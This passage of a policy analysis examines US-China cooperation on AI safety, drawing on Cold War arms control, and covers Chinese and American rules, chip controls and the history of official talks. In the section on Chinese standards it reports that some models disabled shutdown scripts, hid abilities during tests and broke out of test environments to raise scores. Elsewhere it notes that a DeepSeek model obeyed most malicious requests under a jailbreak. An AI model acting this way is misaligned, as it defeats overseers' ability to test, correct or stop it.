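The harm that Soviet cheating did to the United States is less clear. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because biological weapons added little to the power of a country with nuclear ones, so the treaty took away nothing his government wanted to keep. AI differs in a way that supports R Street's argument, because both governments want to keep what a treaty would limit. R Street says that a compliant AI research programme looks the same as one that breaks the rules. That may be less true of the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of chips, but it describes biological research fairly well.

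### Agreements that held

A brief from the Quincy Institute points out that American and Soviet leaders concluded many of their nuclear agreements during periods of intense distrust and even active conflict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the two sides reached these agreements. The United States was ahead in the 1940s and 1950s and tried to stay ahead. By the early 1960s it had lost much of its advantage, and neither country could expect to win a nuclear war. Both kept adding bigger bombs, more warheads per missile and better defences until the resulting instability persuaded them to accept limits.

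These limits applied to objects that the other side could see or measure. In the 1970s, each side counted them mostly by satellite. Satellites were not enough for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because the banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. This was one way around the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, since inspectors could identify the missile without learning much about how its warheads worked.

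The last treaty in the series, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that the American stockpile has fallen from a peak of 31,000 weapons to about 5,200, and the Soviet (later Russian) stockpile from 41,000 to 5,450. The treaties were only partly responsible, because much of the decline came after the Cold War ended and some cuts were unilateral. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of the history he describes.

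China usually stayed out of these agreements. It has perhaps 600 warheads and rejects three-way limits because its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, thinks China's refusal is a closer parallel to AI than the US-Soviet treaties. China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind, and it may treat AI the same way. If so, it would be most willing to negotiate once it had nearly caught up. But in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two rivals who can see each other's capabilities are most tempted to cut corners on safety when they are nearly level.

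The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Countries report what they produce and use, and scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. The protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it and pays poorer countries to comply.

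The Montreal Protocol addressed a danger to every country, as losing control of AI would be. But the incentives favored cooperation much more than they do for AI. An American government analysis at the time found that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so the problem was not a prisoner's dilemma. Manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and CFCs were not a source of military power. The protocol is therefore better evidence that rivals can take safety measures in parallel than that they can agree to a mutual pause.

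R Street's own model for AI is the hotline between Moscow and Washington. The two governments set up this teleprinter link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. In the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Washington used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help an American ship that Israeli forces had hit. A government might need to send the same kind of message if its AI agent broke into a rival's network by accident. Even the hotline came from a signed agreement, and within two months they had also signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

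Given these successes, R Street's lesson holds only in a narrower form. A state should not depend on a limit that it cannot check and that its rival could gain by breaking. Each side could largely check the other's compliance with the nuclear limits, and a hotline doesn't limit either side. A cap on AI development might be too hard to check and too tempting to break for now, but a signed agreement on what counts as a serious AI incident, and how soon to report one, would not have both problems.

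### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

A state can also make its rival safer without either side limiting anything. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from setting the weapons off. According to a January 2025 RAND commentary on AI, the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. It did not share it with China or Pakistan, although in RAND's view circumstances tended to favour sharing there too.

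According to RAND, this was because American and Soviet experts had a history of dealing with each other, and the lack of such a history got in the way with the other two countries. RAND recommends talking to Chinese AI experts now, even if the meetings only restate points of agreement, so that the relationships exist when they are needed. The Americans also worried that better control might encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness, which could increase the overall risk. A safety technique could likewise increase the risk if it made a military AI system seem reliable enough to deploy.

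Hecker recounts that in 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and he took the request to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted, and the legal argument looks weak, because the treaty's ban on assistance concerns states without nuclear weapons and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had received help with the locks from Russia.

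This only partly fits RAND's explanation. By 1982, Chinese and American scientists knew each other well enough for Agnew to walk through the tunnels at the test site, but the officials who made the decision were not part of that relationship. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has studied the same cases, also doubts that the early sharing with the Soviet Union depended on close technical ties, because the idea of a coded lock was simple enough to explain in general terms. More complicated safety systems require detailed help from people who have built them. If the same is true of AI, a published method for testing models could reach China without any relationship between experts, but help with securing a laboratory against theft would probably require one.

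### Pledges and telephone lines between Washington and Beijing

During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two governments pledged not to "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The evidence on compliance is mixed. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge and soon after the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking. By late 2018, a senior US National Security Agency official was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The pledge may have prolonged a lull that had other causes. A promise about the purpose of an AI system would be as hard to enforce.

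Talks have been easy to interrupt. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on climate change and several military and law enforcement dialogues. Kimmel mentions two earlier breaks, one after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and another after an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001. These events had little to do with the subjects under discussion, and a dispute over Taiwan could also lead China to suspend talks on AI.

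The two countries also had a crisis line, the Defense Telephone Link. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on it, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Moscow and Washington built their hotline for use when relations were at their worst, but Beijing seems to have treated answering as a favour that depended on good relations. This weakens R Street's case, because the kind of arrangement it prefers has failed between the United States and China at least once when it was needed. It is also a bad sign for the AI incident line that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026.

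Cooperation on nuclear security went better. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites. In 2016 a joint training centre for nuclear security opened outside Beijing. Both governments recognised the danger, the work involved civilian institutions, and neither side had to give up anything it valued. But according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. The group held an unofficial dialogue at the training centre in July 2026 to keep experts talking.

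### How scientists influenced Cold War arms control

Pugwash, a series of private conferences that began in 1957, is the best-known attempt by scientists to influence both superpowers. At a meeting in 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic earthquake recorders that could detect secret nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in his letters to John Kennedy that winter. But the two leaders could not agree on how many inspections to add, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not ban underground tests.

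Missile defence is a clearer success. Soviet leaders at first saw no reason to limit weapons that only protected people. American scientists spent several years explaining to Soviet colleagues that defences would lead the other side to build more missiles, and in 1972 the two governments agreed to limit missile defences. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that such contacts did affect Soviet policy. He argued that few people could reach the top of the Soviet system, but an idea that got there could become policy quickly because there was little to stop it lower down. Cost and the poor performance of early defences were also reasons to limit them, so we can't know what would have happened without the scientists.

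In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed earthquake recorders near the main Soviet test site, while the US government opposed a complete test ban. Two years later the two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on how to measure them. The scientists removed a technical objection to an existing treaty and did not have to persuade anyone to want one.

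### Whether China has similar channels

China has had channels of this kind, and Hecker's history is the fullest account of how they worked. The physicist Yang Fujia, who had quiet ties to the Chinese weapons programme, first visited Los Alamos in 1978 and arranged visits in both directions over the next 16 years. In 1994 he told Hecker that a visiting scientist could deal directly with the Chinese weapons laboratory, while an official would have to go through the defence bureaucracy, and added "no mixing." Hecker found that the laboratory's director could approve foreign visits and scientific collaborations on his own authority.

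Hecker's hosts that October told him more about their weapons programme than Americans had ever learned, but not that China was testing a warhead at Lop Nur that same week. Friendly scientists can explain how their institutions think about a risk without revealing what those institutions are doing.

The Chinese scientists hoped for joint work in basic physics and showed interest in making weapons safer, but Washington restricted the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides demonstrated in Beijing a complete system for guarding nuclear material. Then in 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China cut off contact with the American laboratories, and American agencies and Congress also discouraged contact. A separate panel under Admiral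 David Jeremiah found that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme, but the panel advised against abandoning scientific contacts.

Attempts to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. A Chinese general demanded that the US Department of Energy state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency and favoured resuming contact, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Meanwhile, Hecker had learned from the Chinese side that the Cox accusations had humiliated its weapons scientists. Even their own families seemed to believe that the scientists had copied their work.

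Unofficial contact survived, and in one case it seems to have changed minds. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues replied that it was not a problem in China. He writes that it took several visits and workshops, with evidence from the September 11 attacks and from nuclear material left behind in Kazakhstan, to convince them otherwise. Chinese agencies then worked with American ones on the Olympic precautions. This account is Hecker's own, and the approaching Olympics would have made Chinese officials pay more attention to the threat anyway. Still, it is a fairly specific example of foreign experts influencing how China assessed a danger that it could reduce without weakening itself.

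Other exchanges had more modest results. Hecker cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts of meetings between American and Chinese nuclear experts, some with officials present. Roberts found that they improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrines and terms but produced no sustained change in policy. Hecker also briefed every administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's on North Korea's nuclear programme, but says his assessments had little effect on what they did.

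These channels have since narrowed. China severely restricted foreign travel by its weapons scientists after 2013, and a recent congressional report accuses the Department of Energy of letting research partnerships strengthen China's military. Hecker dislikes the report, but its supporters could cite parts of his own account. He believes that Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular secrets, and that China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along American lines. Even an AI exchange limited to safety could teach visitors how a leading laboratory organises its research.

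Evangelista's explanation suggests that centralised power in Beijing could make a Chinese adviser with access to Xi very effective. Hecker's contacts reached senior generals and the heads of laboratories, but he describes no case of their changing a decision by China's top leader. On that evidence, China has had contacts like Pugwash, but none as influential as the Soviet ones at their best.

### Problems with arguing from these cases

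People usually choose the cases that suit them. R Street picked two failures. Fujimoto and Benz chose nuclear arms control partly because it has the longest record of hostile superpowers building agreements they could verify, and they left out other comparisons to keep their argument focused. People can also draw opposite conclusions from a single treaty. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, the historian Ernest May writes that commentators in the 1920s cited the Washington Conference as proof that boldness could bring disarmament, but by the 1930s they cited it as an example of wishful thinking. In the early Cold War, sceptics used it to argue for strict enforcement, and political scientists later used it to warn against agreements without lasting public support.

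There are also few cases, and they are not independent of one another. The US-Soviet agreements were all between the same two governments, which had similar arsenals for much of the period, so a dozen successful treaties are not a dozen separate tests of whether rivals can cooperate.

The weapons in these cases also differ from AI. Fujimoto and Benz write that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check, and that AI has no equivalent yet. They also cite three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified in 2023. First, private companies are building AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. Second, nuclear weapons need large physical facilities, while AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories. (This applies less to frontier models, which are very expensive to train.) Third, AI changes much faster. The first US-Soviet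 talks on limiting strategic arms took two and a half years. If AI talks took as long, negotiators would have to write limits that still made sense for models several generations newer. Partly for this reason, Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that governments could start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits.

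## What each government's policies reveal about its incentives

Even a modest confidence-building measure requires both governments to want it, which depends on what each fears from AI and hopes to gain from it. Neither has much reason to be honest about this in public. Speeches are easy to make and may be meant mainly for foreign listeners, so the rules a government imposes on its own companies are usually better evidence of its incentives. But those rules are written by different ministries and regulators, which do not all want the same thing.

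### What China requires of its developers

China's main binding rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. Before offering a model to the public in mainland China, a company may have to register it with the authorities and pass a security assessment. After launch, the company has to police content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

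These rules were first meant to control information. They require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could incite people to overthrow the state. This gives Beijing a formal say over which chatbots reach the Chinese public, but a model can meet these content requirements and still help hackers. When US government testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards) on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, cites this result and adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them, and developers may run evaluations they don't publish.

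The rules also have a gap in the area where they matter most for frontier safety. They apply to companies that provide a service, and Zhao notes that simply releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing one.

More recent Chinese policies come closer to Western researchers' concerns. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI calls the first of its kind in the world. If the final version is strict, it will be stronger evidence of official concern than any speech, because Chinese companies will have to pay to comply.

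Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* points out that a 2025 Chinese regulation requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The Chinese developer Z.ai took down its public list of software flaws that its model had found and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Beijing should therefore hear about a serious accident at a Chinese laboratory. An incident channel would need that information, but Beijing remains free not to share it.

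The gap between binding rules and stated worries is widest in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 is a committee guided by the cyberspace regulator, and Singer calls it China's most influential AI standards body. Drawing on industry reports, the committee warned in September 2026 that some models had disabled the script meant to shut them down, hidden their abilities when they detected a test, or broken out of a test environment into outside systems to raise their scores. It also asked whether self-improving models might develop in ways people cannot foresee or control.

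But the framework is only guidance. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but Zhao says it gives outside evaluators no legal right to observe those checks. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, so it may carry more weight than its legal status suggests. TC260's statement of principles gives development and safety equal weight, then in the next clause makes the promotion of innovation the "first priority".

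### What "safety" and "control" mean in Chinese policy

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. An official who uses it may mean an AI system that resists shutdown, a leak of state secrets or a threat to the Communist Party, and often means all three. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory quoted by China Daily, described the 2025 version of the framework as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. An American safety researcher would probably care about humanity's survival but might see "social stability" as a euphemism for censorship.

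*Kekong* ("controllable") is just as broad. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, says it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An American chip is uncontrollable in the last sense, however well it works, because Washington can cut off the supply. TC260's list of AI's inherent safety risks includes the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to block the global AI supply chain.

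*Shikong*, "loss of control", is closer to the English phrase but also covers milder cases. TC260 uses it both for the severe cases to which Bengio and colleagues limit the English term and for a single warehouse robot whose malfunction sets off errors in the machines around it. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, argues that AI risk means technology escaping from people to Americans, but technology escaping from the order of state and society to China. This contrast is a little oversimplified, since TC260 plainly worries about both.

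Xi linked AI safety to national security in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Safety was the second of his four points. In the official English version, *Full text* (2026), he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the next sentence he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a standard Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions. A Chinese official would not find it odd to cover both subjects in one paragraph.

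Arcesati reports that Xi used the word *shikong* in the speech, the first known time he had applied it specifically to AI. The closest wording in the official English version is the phrase about human control. Even so, she doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its designers intended) in the way the international safety community does. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay that treated human control as including preserving human judgement and power in a world full of AI.

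TC260 repeated Xi's list of measures almost word for word two months later, under the heading of preventing loss of control. But it had already adopted that principle in 2025, so the technical experts seem to have adopted it before Xi did. Not all Chinese experts rank the danger highly. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of human-level AI, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

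Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, attributes the change in tone to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most capable systems as distant. Now that the models are close to the frontier, those dangers are nearer, and a government that wants to lead has to engage with other countries' concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is sincere. The May rules on agents are some evidence that it is, since foreigners were hardly their main audience.

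If American and Chinese negotiators agreed that AI should stay "safe and controllable", each side could interpret the phrase differently. They would do better to name specific behaviour, such as a model breaking into outside systems during a test.

### Open models, a new organisation and two conditions

Xi used the same conference to launch the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has 29 member nations and is based in Shanghai, according to *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows* (ul Khaliq, 2026). He also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also in the DigiChina forum, sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She wants to see broader membership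 before she believes it is working. Beijing, then, is competing over governance itself, and an exclusive deal with Washington would be hard to reconcile with its promise to speak for other countries.

Beijing's support for open-weight models serves the same strategy. Schaefer argues that free Chinese models give Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology, especially while cheap American alternatives are lacking. But this policy conflicts with the aim of keeping AI under control, since users of open models can remove the safeguards, as TC260 itself notes. Rising training costs are another reason for Chinese companies to stop giving away their best models, and Anthropic thinks some have already begun to stop.

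In October 2026 Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreign access through websites or apps. It also exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. A headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described the draft as "not the end of open weight". The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But a foreign criminal could still use a Chinese model online or download one, so the draft looks better suited to keeping know-how in China. Beijing is also adopting a tool that its own standards committee lists as a safety risk when other countries use it.

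Beijing's public terms for talking to Washington appeared on 30 August 2026 in a post by Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports two conditions. The two countries had to jointly distinguish real security threats from "mere technological competition", and the United States had to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussion. According to Perfil's *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*, the account also argued that American proposals for "control" would make China accept an order partly defined by American companies.

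The first condition reflects a real fear and matches what Xi said in July. The second looks more like a bargaining position, because the governments held their first AI dialogue in September, before any American company had signed up to a common set of audits. Either Beijing dropped the condition or it did not regard those talks as substantive. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticises her own side for still not having published a clear agenda for the dialogue, which she says left the Americans to propose most of it.

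### What Washington asks of its companies

The Trump administration stated its priorities in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and the export of American AI to allies. It also promised to enforce chip controls more tightly and resist Chinese influence in international bodies. Like Beijing, the administration encouraged open-weight models, partly because they help spread a country's technology. Safety was a smaller part of the plan, which called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks and invest in research on how to understand and control them.

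By June 2026 the emphasis of US policy had shifted. Xiao describes an executive order and a presidential memorandum from that month that put AI safety within national security policy and promoted the testing of frontier models, especially for risks to computer networks and critical infrastructure. She sees them as a sign that the two governments were starting to worry about similar things. But the American approach has the same ambiguity as *anquan*, because a policy written to protect national security can treat an unsafe model and a Chinese model as the same kind of problem.

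On 29 September, days after Xi left Washington, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised internal controls on its models during training and deployment, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of its board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Several had recently disclosed such incidents.

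The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that it names no common auditor or single method of testing, so each company could choose lenient ones. In early December the White House added deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by then. The deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has met its commitments, but there is no stated penalty for missing one.

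| Measure | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | AI services offered to the public, including their training data |
| China's framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Risks from training to use, including loss of control |
| China's agent-safety standard | Mandatory once complete | AI agents |
| White House accord (2026) | Voluntary | Frontier models in training and deployment |

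China has the stronger legal powers, but it designed them to regulate content and services offered to the public. The American accord directly covers the training of frontier models, but it is voluntary. Neither country gives an independent evaluator a legal right to stay inside a laboratory while a model is trained, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. Both governments seem willing to ask for precautions that do not slow their companies much.

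### Chips and distillation

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These restrictions reveal more about its priorities than the accord does, because they cost American companies sales. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at Chinese laboratories say a shortage of compute is holding them back.

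Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have kept up partly by evading export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies also rent restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover the sale of chips, not their remote use. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models by collecting their answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

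The White House has similarly alleged "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The argument grew more heated in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. According to Xiao, Bessent then suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Some distillation has surely taken place, but nobody outside the laboratories can say how much of a model like Kimi K3 came from it rather than from its developers' own work. This matters for policy because blocking fraudulent accounts would do little to slow a company that could manage without them.

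American policy has not been consistent either. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened the chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them again. Chip companies want the sales, security officials want the restrictions and the president wants a trade deal, so a Chinese analyst would struggle to infer a single American strategy from this record.

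### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In September 2026 Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. This argument is common, and Rendall and colleagues list the Trump administration among those who oppose regulation because they say rivals would gain. Whether Bessent is right depends partly on what China is trying to do.

There is little doubt that China wants to lead in AI. According to Anthropic, Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. People often conflate this with the stronger claim that the Chinese state is trying to build a superintelligence before the United States does and use it to secure lasting dominance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed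 and promoted by US-associated actors", some of whom probably believe it.

Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear to be racing in this sense. They point out that it does not talk publicly as if it were, and that its research is not surrounded by the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The export controls that China drafted in October weaken the second point slightly, though they exempt anything already published. The clearest official call for such a race came from the United States, where in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI.

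Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy. When Xi described his country's progress in July, his examples were smart devices in homes and intelligent manufacturing. *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reports that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the relationship should be "a race of catching up with one another". An ambassador would say this whatever his government's aims, so the industrial policy is better evidence. A government that cared only about reaching superintelligence first would have little reason to spend scarce chips on factories and household gadgets.

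The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, publicly set out a path to superintelligence. Xiao reports that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have also recently discussed AGI in public, emphasizing evaluation and responsible release. Company ambitions like these can become state policy if officials decide to back them.

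A more serious difficulty is that China lacks the chips to race openly, whatever its leaders want. The absence of a Chinese Manhattan Project is therefore weaker evidence of their intentions than it would be if compute were plentiful. A country in this position might sensibly follow close behind and copy what it can, like the follower in Gan's model. Such a follower puts American companies under almost as much pressure as a rival trying to win.

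What a government wants from AI affects how much it would lose by agreeing to limit the most powerful systems. A state that mainly wants productive factories and exports would lose relatively little, while a state counting on superintelligence would lose what it was racing for. On present evidence, China looks more like the first, although some of its companies do not.

That leaves Bessent's remark unproven. On 14 September Reuters asked China's foreign ministry about American calls to slow down, and a spokesman replied that threat narratives and vicious competition would disrupt global governance. Zhao reads this as an objection to the Americans' framing, not as a position on slowing down. The next day the ministry called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The ministry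 did not accept or reject a pause in either statement.

### Would a larger American lead make agreement easier?

Anthropic argues that a larger American lead would make cooperation on AI safety more likely. If Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, it says, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and both governments will hesitate to regulate. It proposes closing the loopholes on chips and distillation so that the United States can "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it says would give Washington more leverage to win Beijing's cooperation. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they are most likely to succeed if the United States negotiates from a position of strength. Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese rivals fell behind.

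The formal models support half of this. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that both sides take fewer risks when the gap between them is large. But a follower that expects to lose has less to gain from a bargain, so in Gan's example an agreement lasted a much shorter time when the United States had a modest advantage. Lu also thinks Beijing began to take the safety of frontier models seriously because China's own models were catching up. If she is right, a wider gap might give American companies more room to be careful, but it might also give Chinese officials less reason to take safety seriously.

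The contrary view is that efforts to widen the lead convince Beijing that talk of safety is a cover for containment. There is plenty of evidence that influential Chinese people see it that way. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian AI and scientific exchange, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Western advocates sometimes give grounds for this suspicion. Zhao notes that Amodei's essay on pacing also called for blocking chip sales to China, and that Beijing would naturally weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal along with its safety benefits.

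Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that the AI race will have many losers and no winners. Rendall and colleagues cite his essay on the danger that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from the island.

The Chinese reaction to Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, offers some evidence for both camps. One of China's leading foreign policy think tanks cited Mythos as an example of why managing AI risk had become a global issue. This is roughly what Anthropic would predict, since an American advance drew attention to a shared danger. But many officials saw the United States as the danger. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, described Mythos as a threat to Chinese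 infrastructure, and Bloomberg has reported that officials feared it would be used as a weapon against their country. They also asked why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes.

How much the size of the US lead matters may depend on the kind of agreement. It should matter little for an incident hotline, which doesn't change either country's capabilities. It matters much more for a limit on development, because a limit imposed while China is far behind could keep it there. A Chinese negotiator who read that Anthropic hoped to "lock in" a lead would have good reason to suspect that a limit would do so.

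Some Chinese experts have proposed ways to hold AI talks without first settling the dispute over chips. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, suggested in May that the two governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings. Xiao asked them to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington did roughly the opposite in the week of the November summit, and Trump and Xi still reached their agreement on military AI. Chip restrictions evidently do not rule out every agreement, but this one did not require Beijing to sacrifice any chance of catching up.

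## The record of official talks

The November 2026 agreement on military AI came after three years of official contact between the United States and China. The talks started slowly, stopped for about a year and a half, and resumed soon after an American company built a model that it would not release to the public.

Official talks began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed a declaration saying that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration set no limits and did not set up a channel between the two governments. Two weeks later, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their officials would discuss AI directly.

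### Geneva, Lima and the freeze

Those officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. A technology director from the White House's National Security Council and a State Department envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the other. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the discussion drifted into politics and trade because of a mismatch between the delegations: the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought political officials. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an article by a participant in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, reports similar complaints from the American side. The Americans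 talked mostly about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese talked mostly about American restrictions on their AI industry.

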